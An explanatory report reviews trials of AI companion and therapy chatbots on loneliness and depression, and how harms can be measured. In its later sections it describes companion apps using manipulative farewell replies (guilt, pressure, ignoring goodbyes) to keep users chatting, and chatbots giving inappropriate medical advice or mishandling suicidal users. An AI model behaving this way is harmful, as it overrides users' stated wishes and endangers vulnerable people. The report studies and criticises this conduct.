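The trial was small, with about 99 students in each group. That gave it 80% power only for effects of around 0.4, or perhaps 0.3 after adjusting for starting scores, so it may have missed a slight benefit from Sam. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, describes the evidence as "initial". UBC stresses that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

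Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika itself, comparing people who talked to it with people who played word games. They measured loneliness with the full 20-question UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and found no significant overall difference between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and place in the community.

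The trial was too small to give a precise result. Even if the observed difference were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.3, which includes the effect of a typical loneliness programme and a similar amount of harm.

Loneliness was also not the main question. Six of Guingrich and Graziano's seven registered hypotheses concerned what happened within the Replika group, and the seventh was about whether people would keep using the app after the trial. Their main finding is that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those people reported a larger effect on their relationships with friends and family. The researchers measured the size of this effect but ignored its direction, so someone who felt that Replika had badly damaged her friendships would score the same as someone who felt it had greatly improved them. They also did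 not randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed, so the link between that and the reported effect may have another cause.

Some student trials have been more favourable. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students given nothing. A product can show a benefit most easily against that kind of control group. PsyPost, a psychology news site, also reports on a study in which students who used Replika became less lonely than students who did standard psychological support activities. This result is the hardest to reconcile with Guingrich and Graziano's. Settling the matter would take a bigger trial, ideally one that measured how much help each group expected.

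So far, "Replika reduces lasting loneliness" has one favourable study and one inconclusive trial behind it.

### Four weeks in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, reports the largest trial and the least favourable result for sellers. The researchers asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot for 28 days, using ChatGPT, Mistral's Le Chat or any other tool. The control group carried on as usual.

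People in the chatbot group ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that surveyed them about their enjoyment would have found no problem.

The researchers committed to their design early, in a *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) dated 3 January, and registered the trial three days later as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. The plan includes predictions of both benefit and harm. Talking to a chatbot might help people express their worries and get on better with others, or it might encourage them to brood and take the place of company. The researchers planned to correct for testing many outcomes at once.

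Fréget and colleagues planned for 10,000 participants and expected 8,000 to finish, enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. In the end, 12,365 people took part. In a trial this large, chance is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern of bad results, but a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. The trial used the three-question UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9. If the standard deviation is 2 points, an effect of 0.06 is 0.12 of a point. A headline saying that chatbots make people lonelier would omit that most of them may never notice the difference.

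It is also unclear whether the AI caused the harm. The researchers told people to talk about their feelings, goals and concerns every day for a month, whether or not they had anything to discuss. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", though a paper diary might do the same. A third group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot would have shown how much of the harm came from the AI and how much from daily brooding. The week-long test of Jessie had the same weakness, as its control group had nothing to do, which made the chatbot look good.

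The trial uses an intention-to-treat analysis and relies on participants' own records of how often they chatted. It therefore measures the effect of being asked to chat. People who seek out a companion app might fare better or worse.

The result supports a fairly specific claim, that French adults asked to have a daily personal conversation with a general chatbot for four weeks became lonelier than similar adults who were not asked. This matters to sellers mainly because the FTC expects them to weigh all the evidence. A seller would find it hard to advertise that daily conversations with AI reduce loneliness while leaving out the biggest trial on the subject.

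### ChatGPT compared with ChatGPT

The trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI can't show that chatbots cause loneliness or that they cure it, though people often cite it as proof of the first claim and sometimes of the second. Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Over four weeks, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. All nine conditions included the chatbot, so the trial can only compare versions of it.

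In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues emphasised that participants were less lonely at the end, especially after using the engaging voice. In the revised abstract of October 2025, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, and news coverage has emphasised this result.

Ophir and colleagues (2025) critiqued the March version in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They argue that because participants chose their own amount of use, distress may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. They also doubt that five minutes a day could do much damage, and note that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

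Part of their argument is wrong. They say that if a man's loneliness fell from 32 to 22 on an eight-question scale while he used the chatbot heavily, his high final score would count as evidence against the chatbot. But Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, so he would have ended up much less lonely than the model predicted, and his heavy use would count in the chatbot's favour. Reverse causation is still possible, because someone who loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for the first week's score cannot correct for that.

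The average fall in loneliness is no better evidence than a company's before-and-after survey of its users, though Ophir and colleagues also think it should be the main lesson. They rightly add that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

The trial does give companies some reason not to advertise a voice version as better for loneliness than a text version.

### Why the results seem to conflict

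Much of the apparent conflict comes from timing. De Freitas and colleagues asked people within minutes of a chat how they felt, while the other teams asked about loneliness more generally, after weeks of use. Li's trial found something like both results in the same students. Talking to Sam eased their negative mood compared with journaling, but their loneliness was no lower at the end. Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller", which is a fair description of a product that can bring regular relief without changing a person's life.

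Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose a man would rate his loneliness at 45 after an evening of doing nothing, 36 after an evening of YouTube, 33 after an evening with a companion app and 25 after dinner with a friend. The app makes him 12 points less lonely if it replaces doing nothing, 3 points less lonely if it replaces YouTube and 8 points lonelier if it replaces the dinner.

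This may explain some of the French result, since the chatbot group ate dinner alone more often. It also suggests that companions could be more useful to people who have nobody to eat with. Dunn made a similar point to UBC. Her students were surrounded by potential friends, but she thought AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

The trials can't confirm this, because none of the main ones recruited people for being lonely. In the French pilot study, the median score on the three-question loneliness scale was 5, just below the usual cut-off. The trials also didn't focus on older people or teenagers, two groups that sellers and regulators particularly care about. Trials with lonely older people are possible, since the Hong Kong trial of telephone calls enrolled more than a thousand of them, but the case for talking robots such as ElliQ still depends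 on surveys. Teenagers are harder to study ethically, and results from adults in their thirties and forties are a poor substitute for results from teenagers.

Differences between the products probably explain less. Sam didn't reduce loneliness over two weeks, even though Li's team designed it as an ideal supportive friend. The French participants mostly had general tools to choose from, which might partly explain their bad result, since De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring chatbot relieved loneliness more than an unemotional one.

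The trials by Li and by Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness, while the larger trial by Fréget and colleagues found an increase. A small increase would fit all three results, because the two smaller trials could easily have missed it. The results would also fit if companions had no effect and being told to discuss one's problems every day slightly increased loneliness. They are much harder to reconcile with a large reduction in lasting loneliness.

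### The trials against the checklist

The first two items on the checklist for judging a trial are whether participants were randomly assigned to get the product and whether the main outcome matches the claim. Most of the trials fail one of these checks when the claim is "reduces loneliness" with no time limit.

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Loneliness result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
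| De Freitas and colleagues, human stranger | 296 after exclusions; 15 minutes | Stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | Better than doing nothing; others unclear | Momentary outcome; small groups |
| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | 1,381; 15 minutes | Two unemotional chatbots | Effect sizes 0.38 and 0.50 in favour | Momentary outcome; expectation |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 676 finishers; 7 days | Daily questions only | About 0.18 in favour, just after chats | No active control; unequal attrition |
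| UBC (Li's trial) | 296; 2 weeks | Peer texting, journal | No better than journal | Too small for typical effects |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183; 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference | Too small; counted finishers only |
| Fang and colleagues | 981; 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant effect of version | No group without a chatbot |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365; 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier than control group | No active control; short questionnaire |

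Guingrich and Graziano's trial passes both of the opening checks because it used random assignment and the full questionnaire. Li's trial probably does too. These are the two smallest trials of lasting loneliness, and both had far fewer than the 393 people per group needed to detect a typical effect. The French trial had ample participants but used the three-question scale. It also tested general chatbots, so it is stronger evidence against a broad claim about "AI" than against a claim about one particular companion.

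All of the trials lasted less than three months, and researchers told participants how often to use the chatbot, whereas customers decide for themselves. The software has also changed. Jessie ran on GPT-3 in 2023 and on a version of GPT-4 in 2024, and a companion on sale today is likely to use a much more capable model. A seller could reasonably argue that its newer product works better than Jessie or Sam, but it would need its own trial to say so in an advert. It could not rely on the favourable results from Jessie while dismissing the others as out of date.

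## What the trials of emotional-support and therapy chatbots found

Sellers of emotional-support chatbots often say or imply that talking to the product will reduce depression, anxiety or distress. Trials suggest that chatbots built for this purpose can reduce symptoms of depression over a month or two, but the results for anxiety are less consistent. Very few of these trials involved companion apps, and staff checked the chatbot's replies throughout the best-known trial.

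### Why claims about depression need different evidence

Depression, unlike loneliness, is a defined medical condition. Clinicians diagnose major depression when someone has had at least five of nine listed symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest, and the symptoms cause serious distress or disrupt daily life. A trial of a depression treatment therefore needs participants who meet that definition, or at least score above a recognised cut-off on a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. If most participants are healthy, the trial can't show that the product treats depression.

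Trials should measure outcomes on a validated symptom scale, one that researchers have checked against clinicians' diagnoses. A user's report of feeling calmer after a chat is evidence about mood, but a person can feel calmer and still be depressed.

Mistakes are also more dangerous, because someone with severe depression who trusts an ineffective chatbot may put off treatment that works. The last item on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers who use the questionnaire need a clinician ready to respond to the answers. That supervision makes a trial safer but less like ordinary use of an app.

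### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. It is generative, meaning it writes new replies instead of choosing from a script. Its developers trained it on mental health dialogues prepared by experts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025.

The researchers recruited 210 adults through adverts on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. They were randomly assigned to Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

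The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a research blog's appraisal of the trial, gives the average changes in depression on the 27-point PHQ-9:

| Time since start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

The effect sizes for anxiety were 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, both large effects. For worries about weight, they were 0.82 and 0.63 at the same points. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for anxiety at four weeks runs from 0.38 to 1.30), but all the intervals exclude zero. Only seven people left the study, so attrition is not a serious concern.

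News reports and Dartmouth itself have often used a larger number. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure compares users' scores with their own scores at the start. If it refers to the eight-week result, users started at about 15.5 points, and a waiting-list group with the same starting score improved by about 27%. In that case, people without access to Therabot improved more than half as much as users did.

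Heinz and colleagues note that a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 is clinically meaningful. The average user's score fell by more than that, but the difference between the groups was smaller than 5 points. The benefit still isn't trivial, because some users probably improved much more than the average and others not at all.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list doesn't establish what caused the difference. Waiting may discourage people from helping themselves, and everyone knew which group they were in. The trial also can't separate the effect of the therapy techniques from that of daily attention, which a friendly chatbot with no training in therapy might provide. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the researchers' own centre, calls for a trial with an active control and a comparison with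 a similar amount of in-person therapy. The Mental Elf adds that about 27% of participants were already receiving treatment, so they used Therabot alongside other care.

Another limitation is that the trial tested Therabot under staff supervision. Trained staff reviewed its replies after they were sent and contacted participants to correct bad ones. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because Therabot had replied inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 people, a company with 100,000 equally unwell users would need to intervene about 26,000 times.

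The trial tested a chatbot together with a safety team, so nobody knows how those 28 situations would have ended without staff. An unsupervised version could have the same average benefit but a few much worse outcomes. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that generative AI without clinical oversight can become dangerous for users in a mental health crisis.

The trial supports this claim: "Adults with symptoms of depression who used Therabot under staff supervision improved more over eight weeks than similar adults on a waiting list." A seller who removed "under staff supervision" would imply that the result also applies to unsupervised use, which the researchers did not test.

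### Flourish and Ash

Flourish is a wellness app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks to users about their feelings and suggests activities such as breathing exercises, gratitude lists and contacting a friend. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave the app to about half of 486 students at three US colleges for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. De Freitas cites this student trial in his review of AI companions. He is also an author of the trial paper, advises the company that makes Flourish and owns shares in it. Two other authors are company employees. Authors without a stake in Flourish led the recruitment and data collection.

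By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than the waiting-list group (an effect size of 0.33) and small gains in resilience and social wellbeing. Their mindfulness stayed about the same, while it declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the students were not a clinical group, and they recommend Flourish for everyday wellbeing rather than as a replacement for treatment. A company could use this trial to support the claim "helps students feel more positive", but not the claim "reduces depression".

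Even the wellbeing results need to be confirmed in a second trial. The researchers tested eight wellbeing outcomes for a difference that grew over time, and the smallest p-value was 0.02. To count as significant under the Holm–Bonferroni method, it had to be below about 0.006. The researchers had asked students to use the app at least two days a week, but only 43% did so throughout, which may have diluted any benefit.

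The company has registered a larger trial. Clinical Trials Finder's *Study of Student Flourishing* lists 2,500 planned participants and a start date of September 2025. The comparison group will receive links to resources from the charity Mental Health America, according to Veeva's *Study of Student Flourishing*. Links are a better comparison than no intervention, but they take up much less of participants' time and attention than a chatbot app.

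A study of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, had longer follow-up but no control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks, which would be a large effect if Ash had caused all of it.

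The results from Therabot's waiting list make that doubtful. Ash's users started at an average of 15.45 points with a standard deviation of 4.95, so a fall of 0.93 standard deviations is about 4.6 points, or 30%. Hull and colleagues argue that control groups in therapy trials typically improve by only 16%. But people on the Therabot waiting list, who probably started at a similar level, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks. Most of the improvement among Ash's users could therefore have happened without Ash, although the two studies recruited different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that Ash does nothing.

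The sample also favours Ash, because Hull and colleagues included only people who had completed at least one later questionnaire. Even so, they classified 57% of participants as non-responders. Only 35% used Ash in the second half of the year, so it is hard to attribute the good scores at 12 months to the chatbot.

### What the pooled trials show

Several recent meta-analyses, which combine many trials into one average effect, cover mental health chatbots. Their results are more consistent for depression than for anxiety.

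*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials of 5,686 participants with at least mild symptoms. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 14 trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible trials, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11. In the table, positive effect sizes favour the chatbot, and brackets show 95% intervals.

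| Review | Depression | Anxiety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | Low certainty, largely from risk of bias |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | No trial at low risk of bias |
| Yuan, Dong and colleagues | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | Few trials, mostly of older chatbots |
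| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not covered | Results differ widely between trials |

An average effect of about 0.5 on depression is respectable, but it is weak evidence about any single product. Gong and colleagues calculated a prediction interval in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between 1.23 in the chatbot's favour and 0.13 against it. The benefit also seems to shrink after treatment ends, to 0.32 for depression and a non-significant 0.19 for anxiety. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials found no substantial effect on either condition after three months.

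For anxiety, Gong and colleagues found a larger effect against passive controls such as waiting lists (0.28) than against active ones (0.18). This is the expected pattern if waiting-list comparisons inflate a treatment's apparent effect. For depression, surprisingly, the effect was larger against active controls (0.60) than passive ones (0.49). Neither difference was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that "active" is too broad a category. Gong and colleagues included usual care in it, alongside placebo treatments and other programmes. Several trials gave the control group a book or e-book, which few people would find as engaging as a conversation. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of this problem, warns that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal education. A better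 comparison would be another chatbot that listens but teaches no therapy techniques. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot trial that compared GPT-4 with such a chatbot, called a "supportive listener". But each chat group had only about 20 Afghan women, who talked to the chatbot for a single hour.

The bias ratings are poor partly because participants nearly always know what they are using, and partly because data are missing. In 16 of Gong and colleagues' 29 trials, the researchers analysed only the people who finished. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rated nine of their 14 trials as raising some concerns about bias and the other five as high risk. They also estimated that statistically significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to end up in their analysis. Some of their trials, which measured anxiety about speaking English or about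 an approaching operation, had little to do with therapy.

Many of the pooled results are outdated. Sixteen of Gong and colleagues' trials tested rule-based chatbots, which follow decision trees that their developers wrote in advance. Woebot, the most famous of the older generation, mostly guided users through prepared conversations. In its 2017 trial, US students used either Woebot or an e-book for two weeks, and depression fell more in the Woebot group. Wysa's best-known early study had no random assignment and relied on data from people already using the app. These studies showed that people will do therapy exercises with software, but they didn't test whether a modern chatbot, which can say almost anything, is effective or safe.

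### Whether a result carries over to another product

The Therabot researchers distinguished their chatbot from companion apps, whose sellers might want to cite the Therabot trial or one of these meta-analyses. The researchers wrote that companion chatbots can be engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025)).

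Therapy chatbots and companion apps handle conversations differently. Therabot's developers designed it to use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which often involves questioning a user's gloomy beliefs. Companion apps are mainly meant to be good company, and agreeing with the user may serve that purpose better. Zhang and colleagues analysed chats donated by Character.AI users and found emotional support in 80% of sessions, but also romantic or intimate role-play in 68% and risky or dark role-play in 31%. No trial of a therapy chatbot tested that mixture. Companion apps may also lack human reviewers like Therabot's, and their users choose when and how long to talk.

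The findings on therapy chatbots may still apply to companion apps, because nobody has identified what makes therapy chatbots work. According to The Mental Elf, Heinz and colleagues suggest three reasons for Therabot's success: its basis in proven therapies, its availability at any time, and its natural, personal conversation. Companion apps share the last two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots that mainly offered social interaction (0.77) than for those that helped with tasks (close to zero).

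That finding is weak evidence for an advertising claim. Researchers did not randomly assign chatbots to be social or task-oriented, so the two sets of trials differed in many other ways. The task-oriented category included any chatbot that gave information or taught a skill, not just those that offered therapy exercises. A chatbot that explains anaesthesia is unlikely to relieve depression, so outperforming it is no evidence that companionship treats an illness.

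A stronger argument is that a capable general assistant may do as well as a specialised product. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning adults to ChatMind, a therapy app, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no chatbot for three weeks. The analysis included 147 of them. ChatMind guided its users through structured sessions about finding solutions to a problem. The ChatGPT group had the same number of conversations, and Kuta asked them to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to an AI therapist.

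Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in the control group. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, so a seller could reasonably add that today's general models are much more capable.

The trial does not establish that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference in depression runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, and a difference at either end would be nearly as large as the benefit of using a chatbot at all. Showing that a general assistant is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse would require about 393 people per group to finish the trial, but this trial started with 44 in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group. The article is also inconsistent about attrition, reporting in the text that 28 of the 44 ChatMind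 users completed the final survey but listing 29 of them as dropouts in a table.

The control group was promised only free access to ChatMind afterwards, so it was in effect a waiting list. Both improvements also fell short of the 3.3 points that Kuta treats as the smallest meaningful change. In the French loneliness trial, by contrast, people asked to have daily personal conversations with general chatbots ended the month in a more depressed mood than the control group. That trial had more than 80 times as many participants as Kuta's. Perhaps ChatGPT helps people who volunteer for something like therapy and does slightly more harm than good when researchers ask a broad sample of adults to confide in it, but neither trial can settle that.

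Chatbots that help users equally on average may still differ in safety. In simulated conversations that Hull and colleagues describe, Ash gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for leading general models. Slingshot AI has an obvious interest in that result, and general models change quickly. But such a gap is possible, so a company that uses a specialised product's symptom scores to support claims about its own chatbot has good reason not to use that product's safety record too.

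A companion company that wants to say its app reduces depression therefore needs a trial of its own app, with depressed participants and the level of supervision that customers will get. Until then, the company can use the Therabot result to justify paying for that trial, but not to support the advertising claim.

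## Measuring harm alongside benefit

A company that says its chatbot improves wellbeing is claiming that the product does more good than harm. The trials described so far mostly measured benefits, and they reported averages, which can improve while a minority of users get much worse.

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion app for three months. Nine hundred become 3 points less lonely on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and the other hundred become 10 points lonelier. The average improvement is (900 × 3 − 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 1.7 points. The company could truthfully advertise that figure without mentioning the users who became lonelier, but it would be taking a legal risk, because the FTC can treat the omission of an important fact as deceptive.

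Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many people in each group got worse by more than measurement error could explain. Some people get lonelier over any three months, so if 10% of app users and 6% of the control group got worse, the app probably accounts for about 4 of the 10 cases per 100 users.

Averages can mislead in usage data too. OpenAI found that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% of them chat for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That small group matters more for safety than the average does, and among 10 million teenagers it could be almost 200,000 people.

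The same person can also experience both benefit and harm. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion apps, who described emotional support and practice for social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. A single wellbeing score would not show these benefits and harms separately.

### Which harms to count, and how

An adverse event is any harm that occurs during use or a trial, whether or not the product caused it. Medical researchers generally call an event serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Recording every event prevents a company from dismissing each one as a coincidence. Comparing the trial groups then shows whether the product's users had more of them.

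| Harm | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots | No agreed cut-off for chatbot users |
| Displacement of human contact | Hours spent with people in person; Lubben Social Network Scale | People remember hours poorly |
| Reinforced delusions | Peters Delusions Inventory before and after; clinicians' review of chats | Very ill people may leave the trial |
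| Mishandled suicidal statements | Share of replies that refer the user to suitable help | Experts disagree about good replies |
| Distress when a product changes or closes | PHQ-9 and questions about grief, before and after | Companies rarely announce changes early |
| Sexual content reaching minors | Share of test chats on under-18 accounts that turn sexual | Misses teenagers with adult accounts |

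Researchers can measure suicidal thoughts with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which distinguishes a passing wish to be dead from a plan or an attempt.

Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot for comfort so heavily that the user is distressed without it or it displaces other support. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify. OpenAI monitors for signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). A company could adopt a similar definition, but it should write it down before it starts counting cases.

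Few trials measure what happens to users when they lose access to the chatbot. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play. The study found more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than a similar study of ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. Participants also lose the chatbot when a trial ends, so researchers should check on them a few weeks later.

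Apps can close abruptly. While Common Sense Media was preparing *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), two of the five apps being tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores without warning or referrals to other care. Together, they had more than 3 million users.

### Why small trials miss rare events

If an event happens to a share p of users, the chance that none of n users experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 users and a true rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a trial of 300 users records no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a trial records no events, dividing 3 by the number of users gives approximately this upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three.

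Ruling out a rate of serious harm above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users with no cases. Only participants given the product count toward that total, so a trial with two equal groups would need 6,000 people. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 78 people in the Replika group finished. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate over those three weeks could have been almost 4%.

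The rule assumes that researchers notice every event. People in crisis may be more likely than others to stop answering questionnaires, so attrition can hide the most serious cases.

Showing that a product causes a rare event is harder still, because some events would have happened anyway. Suppose one in 1,000 participants would attempt suicide during a trial if they didn't use the app, and the app doubles that rate. The trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even the French loneliness trial, with 12,365 people in total, was far too small to detect such an effect reliably.

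A company therefore needs both a trial, which can show cause and effect but includes few people, and monitoring of real use, which covers far more people but has no control group. Monitoring should include a simple way for users and families to report harm, a clinician who reviews a sample of conversations, and a record of which software version was running. Chat logs alone aren't enough, because a user who is taken to hospital stops sending messages, just as a user who loses interest does.

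### What OpenAI found in real conversations

The best-known figures of this kind are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those shares to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 900 million users |
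|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |

ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people. Many may have been suicidal before they opened it, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the shares could be much higher on a companion app that attracts lonely or troubled users.

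OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly affect the estimates, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. If 1,000 of a million users are at risk, it flags 900 of them and 999 others. The company would report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.1%, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

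OpenAI has published no new estimates since, though it has continued to report test results. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long simulated conversations. It doesn't give the starting level, so readers can't work out how often the chatbot still fails.

Monitoring can also make a safety feature look more effective than it is. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI said almost half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped chatting within five minutes. Many of those chats would have ended in that time anyway. The company could measure the reminder's effect by randomly withholding it from some users.

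### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Some harms come from a product's design, and outsiders can look for these directly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

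The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the wellness app, had none. The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
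- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

The headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but software wrote the users' messages. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which can be as mild as what a friend might say. De Freitas has a financial interest in Flourish, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the comparison.

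Most users may seldom see these replies, because they leave without saying goodbye. In the earlier week-long study of daily chats, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in about 12% of conversations. If Replika users said goodbye as often, about 4% of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply, or roughly one a month for a daily user. But people who exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so the heaviest users would see the most manipulative replies.

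An experiment with 1,161 US adults tested whether the tactics work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, participants said goodbye and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Those who got the polite reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those told that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say and 42 to 63 seconds for the other tactics. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

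The experiment found that the farewell tactics delayed people by about a minute in a single session. It did not measure loneliness or dependence, and nobody has yet shown that months of exposure to these tactics makes users worse off. But the tactics are hard to justify for a company that promises better wellbeing, because they override the user's stated wish to leave.

### Tests with simulated users

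Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot, so they write messages as if from a person in distress and judge the replies. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from teen accounts and accounts registered to adults, about half before OpenAI launched its teenage version in August 2026 and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that the replies to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should include a referral to a crisis or medical service.

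| Reply to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The change in the middle row is about six replies, which could easily be chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. The failure rate after launch is more informative. About a quarter of the replies gave no resource when the psychiatrists thought one was necessary, though clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound.

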